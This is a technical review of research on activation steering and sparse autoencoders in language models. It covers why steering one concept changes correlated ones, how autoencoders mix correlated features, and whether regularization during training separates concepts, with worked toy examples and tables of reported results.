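*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared side effects with the angles between directions, which Siu and colleagues didn't do. It defined 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and initiative, and built difference-of-means vectors for them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the side effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength.

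Between a third and a half of all pairs had a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on held-out behaviours. The best of five alternative similarity measures reached 23%, and which measure did best depended on the model.

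This is a poor result for the cosine, especially since contamination from unbalanced contrast texts should have raised cosines and side effects together.

One problem with using the cosine to predict side effects is that it is symmetric and they are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each concept significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. Separate readouts can easily produce this pattern. Suppose December and Christmas overlap by 0.6 as before, and the next layer reads December along $(1, 0)$ and Christmas along $(-0.2, 1.4)$. Each readout returns 1 for its own concept. Steering towards Christmas raises the December reading by 0.6, but steering towards December lowers the Christmas reading by 0.2.

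Opposite signs can't explain most of the failure, though, because the other 74 to 82% of these pairs had matching signs, which a symmetric measure could in principle predict. A bigger problem may be that the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected. Some behaviours change easily whatever one steers, and a cosine doesn't measure this.

A single pattern also accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviours changed with it. In the models' unsteered output, the largest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variance. This difference counts against the idea that steering simply reproduces the correlations in a model's ordinary writing. However, averaging may explain part of the gap, because each side effect is an average over many outputs, and scores for single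 outputs contain more noise.

Ong and colleagues predicted the sign of side effects more accurately with a method that treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. Using unsteered text, they learned a map $T$ from changes at the steered layer to changes four or five layers later, where they applied a linear probe for the affected behaviour. In effect, this replaces the dot product $r \cdot v$ with $r \cdot Tv$. The method gave the right sign for 68 to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. The probe and the layers in between therefore contain useful information that the angle between two steering vectors leaves out.

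### Similar concepts and shared subspaces

Similarity of meaning can be a better guide to side effects within a family of related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They used these ratings to map the concepts, placing those with similar ratings close together. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distance on the map correlated with the size of the effect at 0.65 across six emotions and 0.42 across six genres.

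The prediction failed for a third set, of six concepts with no common theme. Steering these concepts had larger off-target effects than steering emotions or genres, even though the map had little structure to explain them. Bigelow and colleagues note that some of these concepts were correlated in the stories. For example, animals in stories often talk, so those stories also involve magic.

The successful correlations also need some caution, partly because they may include each concept paired with itself. Six concepts give 36 ordered pairs if self-pairings are counted, and the reported significance for genres is consistent with that number. The six self-pairings have zero distance and usually the largest effects, so including them would strengthen the correlation. The map also comes from the model's ratings rather than from angles between steering vectors, although a map made from activations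 gave similar distances.

In the same experiments, later layers undid an intervention. When Bigelow and colleagues steered along a probe's direction at one layer, the change appeared there but disappeared within a few layers. It reached the output only when they steered several consecutive layers at once, whereas difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer. A dot product at the steered layer may therefore predict a side effect that never reaches the output.

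Another possibility is that single directions are too simple, and that behaviours share larger subspaces. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represented each behaviour by a plane in activation space. They mostly studied five categories of request that a model may refuse. Their measure of overlap between two planes is

$$\text{overlap} = \tfrac12\left(\cos^2\theta_1 + \cos^2\theta_2\right)$$

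where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the principal angles between the planes. It is 1 for identical planes and about 0.0005 for random planes in Llama-3-8B. Instead of adding a vector, they removed the part of the activations that lay in one category's plane, then measured how the model's preference between refusing and complying changed for the other categories.

One category often strongly affected another, but not the reverse. The size of the effect correlated with overlap at about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, so overlap explained 12% and 4% of the variance. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. Large effects occurred mainly when two planes overlapped and the removed plane was also close to the directions that track the model's final decision. The cosine between two behaviours doesn't measure how close the removed plane is to those directions.

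In this test, Sharma and colleagues calculated the overlaps after taking out the decision directions, but the planes they removed from the activations still included those directions. The shared directions could have caused most of the effects. This would also explain why, in three smaller models, removing one category's plane changed the other categories 91 to 96% as much as its own, on average. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that overlap doesn't predict side effects.

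### How side effects depend on strength

A cosine doesn't change with steering strength, but side effects can change sign. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified language model that has learned the next-token probabilities in its training data perfectly. Its score for each token is then the log of that token's probability, plus a constant. Adding a difference-of-means vector with strength $a$ changes the probability of token $z$ to

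$$p_a(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{a M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the average log probability of $z$ in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. A token's probability rises as long as its $M(z)$ is above the current average over all tokens, and falls after that. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then decline.

For example, suppose "December" has $M = 2$, "Christmas" has $M = 1$ and all other tokens have $M = 0$.

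| Strength $a$ | "December" | "Christmas" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| 3 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Moderate steering towards December doubles the probability of "Christmas", while strong steering cuts it by more than half. Researchers who test the same vector at different strengths could therefore report opposite side effects.

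The formula contains no concept directions or angles. If a model predicts its training data perfectly, the data and the contrast texts determine every side effect, however the model arranges its concepts. This is strong theoretical support for the view that data and vector construction matter more than regularization. But the assumption excludes the cases in which regularization should matter most, because a network that has merged two concepts can't predict perfectly if the difference between them affects the next token.

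Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall. They also proved that in their theoretical model, when steering is weak, the loss grows with the square of the steering strength, so any steering makes the model a little worse at predicting ordinary text. The eleven language models showed this too. At very large strengths, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, because the normalization step before the output leaves only the steering direction.

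These results differ from Park and colleagues' theorem, in which off-target concepts stay constant. One reason is that Taimeskhanov and colleagues track a concept's total probability, which can fall even when the relative probabilities of two words that differ only in that concept stay the same.

Steering can cause this kind of general damage even when concepts don't overlap. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage as activations leaving the region they normally occupy. How quickly they leave depends on whether the steering direction runs along that region or cuts across it.

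A steering vector's length may therefore matter more than its angle to other vectors. Billa (2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*) steered Gemma-2-2B with vectors for 27 concepts and measured how much the output changed on 50 unrelated prompts. The rank correlation between vector length and this change was 0.96. A vector separating Europe from Asia (length 112.5) changed the output about six times as much as one separating mammals from birds (length 57.8). Ong and colleagues gave all their vectors the same length, which removed this influence from their comparison.

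### How sensitive the output is to a direction

Steering along some directions also does more damage than steering along others at the same strength. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) ranks directions by how much the rows of the unembedding matrix vary along them. In 17 models, vectors for 27 word-level concepts lay disproportionately along low-variance directions. Parts of speech were slightly easier to read from the high-variance directions in six of eight models.

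They then split each concept vector and steered with only the part in the highest-variance tenth of directions or only the part in the lowest-variance tenth. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 383% and 223%. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar difference, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. In some models, then, a vector may harm fluency because it overlaps with directions the model uses for grammar. Comparing the vector with other concept vectors would not reveal this overlap.

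Sensitivity also varies with the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied the change in a concept's probability under a small steering step. Let $u$ be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the activations into changes in the token scores. Then

$$\Delta P \approx a\;\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(u)\;\mathrm{corr}_p(u, Jv)$$

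where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the step changes the output at all, responsiveness how easily the concept's probability can change in this text, and alignment whether the step favours the concept's tokens.

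They applied the formula to the steered concept, but it also works for a correlate. If Christmas tokens have a total probability of $P$, their responsiveness is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.03 in a text where $P$ is 0.1% and 0.3 in one where $P$ is 10%. If the other factors are equal, the same December vector changes the probability of Christmas about nine times as much in the second text, so a single cosine can't predict both changes.

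Across four models, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the activation space, and these directions varied from text to text. Steering had 84% less effect on its target when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect. The effect of an overlap between two concept directions therefore depends on both its size and how strongly that part of the space influences the output, so a small overlap can matter more than a large one.

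### Model size and the missing experiment

If narrow layers force concepts to share directions, wider models should be easier to steer without side effects. The closest evidence is Billa's comparison of five language models of different sizes from the Pythia family. Billa counted a concept as steerable if applying the model's output matrix directly to the activations of at least one layer gave the correct word for more than 10% of prompts. The last row of the table gives the measured effect of steering, averaged over 23 concepts.

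| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable concepts | 5 of 23 | 6 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 9 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts rose with model size and then levelled off. The measured effect was more than three times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but the 410-million-parameter model already matched the largest. A predictor of steering grew steadily, but steering itself followed it only loosely.

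Model size is also a poor proxy for activation width, because larger models usually have more layers and parameters as well as wider activations, and they store more facts. Billa found that when Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, the output matrix recovered 47 to 95% of answers, depending on the type of question, but at most 17% when the model answered incorrectly. A larger Pythia model might therefore have more steerable concepts because it answers more of the questions correctly. These results also concern effects on the target, and a model could become easier to steer while its side effects stayed the same or grew.

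A direct test would be to train language models that differ only in weight decay, or only in width, and compare their steering side effects. A limited search found no such study for weight decay. Han and colleagues varied weight decay in pretraining but tested probes and further training, not steering. For width, the closest substitute is Billa's comparison of model sizes.

Studies of side effects within a single model can't show how regularization changes them. Ong and colleagues' figure of 19% measures how well cosines explain differences in side effects between pairs of behaviours inside a model, under whatever regularization its developers used. If more weight decay raised every overlap by the same amount, every side effect could grow even though the cosines might explain no more of the differences between pairs.

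## What correlated concepts do to sparse autoencoders

Researchers often take steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder instead of computing them from contrasting texts. The autoencoder is also a small network with a limited width and sometimes a weight penalty, so it can merge December and Christmas for the same reasons a language model might. A steering vector labelled "December" could then affect Christmas even if the language model stores the two in perpendicular directions.

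For activations $h$, a typical sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets most of the numbers in $z$ to zero and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary has an encoder direction, which determines how active the entry is, and a decoder direction, which the entry adds to the reconstruction. To steer with an entry, researchers usually add its decoder direction to the model's activations.

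### Too few entries

An autoencoder with fewer entries than there are concepts can reduce its error by mixing correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this feature hedging. The paper's smallest example has two concepts and one entry. Suppose the network represents December along $(1, 0)$ and Christmas along $(0, 1)$, and that 30% of texts mention only December, 10% mention both and 60% mention neither. The entry's encoder and decoder both use the unit vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

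The autoencoder reconstructs each text by projecting its activations onto the entry. For a text that mentions only December, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. For a text that mentions both, it is $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

| Entry | Error from December-only texts | Error from texts with both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
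| Pure December, $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Best entry, $(0.96, 0.29)$ | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| Equal mixture, $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |

A pure December entry captures none of Christmas in texts that mention both. If the entry tilts slightly towards Christmas, the error on those texts falls in proportion to the angle, while the error on December-only texts rises with the angle squared, so a small tilt always reduces the total error. The best angle is about 17 degrees.

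Steering with the best entry raises the Christmas reading by 0.30 for each unit it raises the December reading, even though the network stores and reads the two concepts separately. If 10% of texts mentioned only December and 30% mentioned both, the side effect would be 0.85. The calculation is nearly the same as for the linear network with a one-dimensional hidden layer, which also kept only the strongest direction.

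A penalty on activity hardly changes the best entry here, because the mixed entry is active on the same texts as the pure one. In another toy model, where Christmas-like concepts could also occur alone, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. The penalty couldn't remove the mixing between concepts that rarely occur together, where the entry includes a negative amount of the other concept. With two entries, the autoencoder recovered both concepts exactly, whether they were correlated or anti-correlated.

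Feature absorption can occur in a wide autoencoder when one concept appears only together with another. For example, an entry for US cities might stop responding to New York because a separate New York entry takes over. The New York entry's decoder direction then includes "US city" as well. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, while hedging comes from reconstruction error, so enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

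### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true concept directions in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 entries to a copy of each, and continued training both versions. If an old entry had absorbed part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own entry. They measured how much the old decoder directions had changed along the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

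By this measure, hedging was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 entries or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 entries. That remaining value is weaker evidence of hedging than the steep fall, because the measure could be slightly positive without any hedging. Random directions spread evenly over activation space, while training changes probably concentrate where the activations vary most.

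In one case, the researchers added a single entry to a dictionary of 8,192, and it responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old entry that lost the most along the new entry's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Style sheet links are the kind of correlate one would expect that old entry to have absorbed.

A Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption by requiring each of a series of nested groups of entries to reconstruct the activations on its own. But each inner group is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific concept to a general entry's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the inner groups less weight in the loss so that the two faults would roughly cancel.

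In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect entries. When the specific concepts differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all three. On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested groups, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several tests. But higher weights on the inner groups worked better in a test of removing one of two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. The researchers couldn't explain this exception, which matters because that test is the most similar to separating December from Christmas.

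### Too few active entries

A dictionary can have an entry for every concept and still mix them if too few entries can be active at once. L0 is the average number of active entries per token, and researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proved that training rewards mixing when L0 is below the true number of active concepts.

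In their worked example, 40% of inputs contain only the first concept, 40% contain both and 20% contain neither. The dictionary has two entries, but only one can be active at a time. A correct dictionary, with one entry for each concept, has an average error of 0.4 because it misses the second concept whenever both are present. Tilting the first entry towards the second concept lowers the error to 0.154. The error falls to zero if the first entry represents only the first concept and the other points halfway between the two, but then no entry represents the second concept alone.

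More generally, they proved that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more concepts than there can be active entries. In their proof, which leaves out biases, mixing concepts reduces the error as long as the concepts sometimes occur together. In the toy autoencoders they trained, mixing was positive for correlated concepts, negative for anti-correlated ones and absent for independent ones, probably because the bias can account for a concept's average presence.

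A larger toy model had 50 perpendicular concepts, with 11 active on average, and the autoencoder had 50 entries. With L0 at 11, the autoencoder recovered the concepts. With L0 at 5, every entry was a mixture, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Choosing autoencoders by reconstruction error would therefore favour the wrong one. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many entries stayed correct. Lowering L0 to the right value during training repaired the dictionary, but raising it from too low a value did not fully repair it.

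To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso computed the average absolute cosine between decoder directions. Mixing a common concept into many entries makes their directions more similar, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of entries also worked best as classifiers at roughly that L0. Most public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

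The measure is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one, because the curve can be flat over a wide range. It also can't be used to tell where an overlap comes from, since concept directions that overlap in the network would raise the measure too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 is partly why steering with autoencoder entries often works poorly. Steering with a mixed entry pushes the model towards several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. They didn't test this by steering.

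### Overlap that depends on the autoencoder's design

Two autoencoders can also give different overlaps for the same network. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several designs on activations from Pythia-160M. They measured the interaction between two entries as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are decoder directions of length 1. Overlap between entries that are never active together contributes nothing. A positive value means that the entries reinforce each other in the reconstruction, much like the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found in networks themselves.

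In the most constrained design, the encoder and decoder used the same directions, all of length 1, and there was no encoder bias. Entries that were often active together became nearly perpendicular, even as the average squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose. Costa and Tolooshams derive this effect from how the encoder works. If the entries for December and Christmas overlap and both are active, each adds to the other's encoder reading, and this design can correct the error only by reducing the overlap.

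Adding a bias, letting the encoder directions change length, or separating the encoder from the decoder removed this pressure. With separate encoders, many pairs of entries that were active together had overlapping decoder directions, but each entry's encoder responded little to the other's decoder direction. An entry can therefore detect December without responding to Christmas, even though its decoder direction overlaps with the one for Christmas. Because steering uses the decoder direction, an entry's ability to detect a concept without its correlates is weak evidence that steering with it will affect only that concept.

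### Penalizing the autoencoder's weights

Weight penalties have a large effect on these dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a squared-weight penalty to autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each dictionary started with 16,384 entries. The decoder directions had a fixed length of 1, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder.

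They trained each version from three random starting points and compared the dictionaries. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in another run. Among live entries, meaning those whose encoder and decoder directions still roughly agreed, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also reduced the number of live entries from 16,384 to 1,699 in the version used for steering. If the other runs were similar, the number of shared entries rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so most of the increase in the percentage came from having fewer live entries. Agreement between runs is also poor evidence that an entry is pure. In the one-entry example, only one direction minimizes the error, so every run would learn the same mixture of December and Christmas.

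To test steering, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live entries from each dictionary and had a language model describe what each responded to. They then steered with each described entry on three prompts, and another language model judged whether the output had moved towards the description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty (57 of 900 outputs) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

The denominators differ because all 300 entries from the unpenalized dictionary received valid descriptions, but only 185 from the penalized one did. The researchers left out the other 115, so the 13.0% applies only to entries that a language model could describe. If those 115 had been included and all had failed, the rate would have been 8.0%, close enough to 6.3% that the difference could be chance. The true rate could be higher than 8.0%, but the doubling from 6.3% to 13.0% depends on leaving those entries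 out.

Jedryszek and Crook first expected the penalty to help by making the decoder directions more perpendicular. At the sparsity level they used for steering, the average absolute cosine between the directions of live entries barely changed, from 0.043 to 0.042. The average fell more clearly when more entries could be active, but they didn't test steering at those levels. They therefore suggest that the penalty helped by pruning weak or redundant entries that would have caused interference.

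That explanation needs refinement, because steering adds only one entry's direction and doesn't use the rest of the dictionary. Pruning can help only if it leaves better entries to sample from or changes the directions that the remaining entries learn.

Jedryszek and Crook didn't train an unpenalized autoencoder that starts with about 1,700 entries, though they suspect it would behave much like the penalized one. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of a smaller dictionary. They also measured only whether steering moved its target, so the penalty may have increased side effects. Feature hedging gives some reason to expect this, since the remaining entries have to represent what the missing ones would have.

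### Finding where the mixing happened

A direction labelled "December" may also represent Christmas because the network mixed the two concepts, the autoencoder did, or both did. The clearest way to isolate the autoencoder's effect is to keep the network fixed and change only the autoencoder's training data. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between a pair of properties, such as positive sentiment and science.

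Linear probes matched their concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. The network hadn't changed, so the decline must come from the probes. Most autoencoder entries were informative about only one concept, but steering with them still changed others. The table shows their selectivity, which is the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the other concepts. The last row is for an autoencoder trained on differences between the activations of paired sentences.

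| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Paired differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.3 is low. It means that each of the seven to nine other values, such as past tense or negative sentiment, changes by roughly 40% as much as the target on average. But selectivity didn't consistently fall as the correlation rose, so correlation in the autoencoder's training data can't explain most of these side effects. They could come from the network, later layers or other faults in the autoencoder. The scores also average over all the concepts, which could hide a larger change in the correlated pair.

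Mueller and colleagues also steered with two entries at once and found that the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects. By the readout rule, the effects of two mixed vectors would also add up, so this result doesn't show that the entries are clean.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created artificial activations containing 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries and scored how well each entry detected its closest concept. The best design reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.88. Linear probes on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts, so the information was present and much of the loss came from the autoencoders. Stronger correlations slightly lowered the entries' scores but improved reconstruction,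 as expected from hedging.

These methods suggest several checks for a December entry that also affects Christmas.

| Check | Result if the autoencoder mixed them | Result if the network mixed them |
|---|---|---|
| Add entries or correct L0 | The side effect shrinks | The side effect remains |
| Retrain the autoencoder on texts where the concepts are independent | The side effect shrinks | The side effect remains |
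| Train a probe on texts that mention only one of the concepts | The probe separates them better than the entry does | The probe fails too, if they have fully merged |
| Compare the entry with vectors from balanced texts | The entry contains some of the Christmas vector | The entry matches the December vector but still affects Christmas |

The last check can detect both causes at once if the balanced texts give accurate concept directions. In the earlier example, where the stored overlap is 0.3, a clean December direction, $w_1$, has a side effect of 0.30 on Christmas. If the autoencoder has instead learned $w_1 + 0.3\,w_2$, where $w_2$ is the Christmas direction, the side effect is 0.55.

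For this check, the researcher has to fit the entry as a combination of both concept vectors, which gives a Christmas coefficient of zero for the clean entry and 0.3 for the mixed one. The cosine with the Christmas vector is not enough, because even the clean entry has a cosine of 0.3 with it. If the network has fully merged the concepts, the fit has no unique solution, and the probe in the third check is the better test.

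## Whether training for separation makes concepts easier to control

No repair after training can separate concepts that a network has merged, so the remaining option is to train with a regularizer that keeps them apart. Researchers have tried this with image classifiers, a toy model of colours and a language model with 8 billion parameters. They did not measure in any of these projects whether steering one concept left its correlates unchanged.

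### Two penalties for an image classifier

Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, compared two penalties on the activations just before a classifier's output. Both use three matrices:

$$\Phi = \tfrac1N Z^\top Y, \qquad \Psi = \tfrac1N Z^\top Z, \qquad \Omega = \tfrac1N Y^\top Y$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the activations for one of $N$ images, and the matching row of $Y$ has a 1 for the image's class and zeros elsewhere. Each column of $\Phi$ therefore points along the average activation of one class. These columns span what Kirti and Zylberberg call the signal subspace.

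The first penalty is smallest when the columns are orthogonal and equally long:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \|\Phi^\top\Phi - \lambda I\|_F^2$$

The second concerns nuisance variation, which means differences between images of the same class:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Phi^\top(\Psi - \Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^\top)\,\Phi\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the covariance within classes after subtracting the class averages. Multiplying by $\Phi$ on both sides restricts this covariance to the class directions.

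For example, suppose two equally common classes have average activations $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and blurring an image shifts its activations by 0.4 in either direction along some axis. If the shift is along the first axis, the second penalty is 0.04. If it is along the third, the penalty is zero, even though the shift is just as large. The network can therefore avoid the penalty by moving the effect of blur to an axis where the class averages are the same, instead of reducing it.

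On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the first penalty produced the most orthogonal class averages but lowered test accuracy. The second penalty, combined with weight decay, gave the highest accuracy, though the differences were small. On the validation images used to choose the settings, accuracy was 72.2% with weight decay alone, 72.1% with the first penalty added and 73.0% with the second.

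The second penalty made a larger difference on images of eight types of blood cell. Kirti and Zylberberg trained on clean images and tested on images with eleven kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths.

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Share of corruption variance inside the signal subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 97.8% | 57.9% | 61% |
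| With orthogonal classes | 97.8% | 57.3% | 58% |
| With nuisance moved away | 97.4% | 61.0% | 16% |

They then estimated the ten main directions of corruption on separate validation images and projected them out of the test activations, without retraining. In the network with the second penalty, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 60.9% to 69.3%. In the other two networks, the procedure lowered accuracy because the corruption directions also carried information about the class.

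This is good evidence that training for separation can reduce the side effects of a later intervention. Projecting out a direction is closely related to steering, and class accuracy captures the most important side effect. But the corruptions were not correlated with the classes, because the researchers applied every corruption to every test image. A scanner artifact that appears mostly with one diagnosis would be a harder test. The weight decay in the blood-cell networks was also only 0.000001, so the results don't show how either penalty would compare with strong decay.

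The classes in both datasets are mutually exclusive, which matters a great deal for the first penalty. Suppose someone applied it to December and Christmas, which each appear in 90% of the texts that mention the other. If the network stores them along unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ with overlap $c$, the average activations are $w_1 + 0.9\,w_2$ for December texts and $w_2 + 0.9\,w_1$ for Christmas texts. Their dot product is

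$$(w_1 + 0.9\,w_2)\cdot(w_2 + 0.9\,w_1) = 1.8 + 1.81\,c$$

which is zero at $c = -0.99$. The penalty would therefore push the two concepts into nearly opposite directions, and in a text that mentions both they would almost cancel. Penalizing the columns of $\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}$ instead would correct for the co-occurrence and favour an overlap of zero. Researchers can't simply reuse a penalty designed for exclusive classes on concepts that occur together.

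### Anchoring a few concepts

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, constrain only a few chosen concepts. They trained small autoencoders to compress colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five dimensions and rebuild them. The network scales every activation vector $\hat z$ to length 1. For examples labelled "red", the loss includes an extra term

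$$1 - \hat z \cdot v, \qquad v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$$

which pulls them towards the first axis. A second term adds $(\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}$ for each pair of examples, so that activations don't bunch together. The high power means that it affects only near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.00003.

Anchoring took labels on only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples, and even pure red received its label just 8% of the time.

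To suppress red, the researchers subtracted the component along $v$ from activations on the red side of the axis. The mean squared error for red rose from zero to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network turned red into middle grey. Errors for lime, cyan and purple stayed at zero.

Permanent removal was less selective at first. When they set to zero all the weights that write to or read from the red dimension, the error rose to 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. Anchoring a concept to an axis doesn't keep other concepts off that axis, and here the network had put cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end. Prieto and colleagues' narrow ReLU autoencoder similarly put concepts that rarely occur together at opposite ends of a line.

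The researchers therefore added penalties that pushed every example away from the red dimension early in training, and let the anchor pull red back in later. Removing the dimension then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan unchanged. However, this network also had five dimensions instead of four, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra dimension. The researchers didn't report results for a five-dimensional network without the added penalties.

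These figures describe the most selective of 60 training runs for each design. Suppression was consistently selective across runs, with a colour's similarity to red explaining an average of 95% of the variation in error. For permanent removal with a reserved dimension, the average was 86%, and the results varied much more between runs.

Suppressing red also changed similar colours. The error grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red, which implies an error of about 0.13 for a vivid orange, or 44% of the error for red. Fraser and Wielopolski regard this gradual decline as a sign that the intervention reflects how colours are related. That is reasonable for orange, which contains a lot of red. But someone who wants to remove the concept of December and keep Christmas would consider the same pattern a large side effect.

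The experiment didn't include correlates either. The training colours covered the whole range evenly, so the amounts of red, green and blue were independent. A network might treat concepts that are similar differently from concepts that occur together. The researchers also used no weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show whether an anchor would hold against a regularizer that favours sharing.

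### Concepts built into a language model

The company Guide Labs has tried a related idea at a much larger scale. Its Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing one token at a time. Guide Labs (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it splits the final activations into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{labelled concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unlabelled concepts}} + \;\varepsilon$$

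Each of 33,732 labelled concepts has a direction, the vector $K_i$, and a number $k_i$ that measures how strongly the concept is present. Another 101,196 concepts have no labels, and the model learns what they represent. The remainder of $h$ is $\varepsilon$. Token scores are linear in $h$, so each concept's contribution to a score is known exactly.

An automatic annotator labelled passages of the training text with the concepts they contain. One loss trains the $k_i$ to match these labels, and another trains the unlabelled concepts to account for what the labelled ones leave out. Steering towards a concept means adding its direction $K_i$ to the activations in several layers. Guide Labs argues that this is better than estimating a direction after training, because the model already uses $K_i$.

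According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model learns disentangled representations "by construction". But the penalty behind this claim only reduces the covariance between the labelled and unlabelled parts of $h$. If December and Christmas both have labels, the penalty does nothing to separate them.

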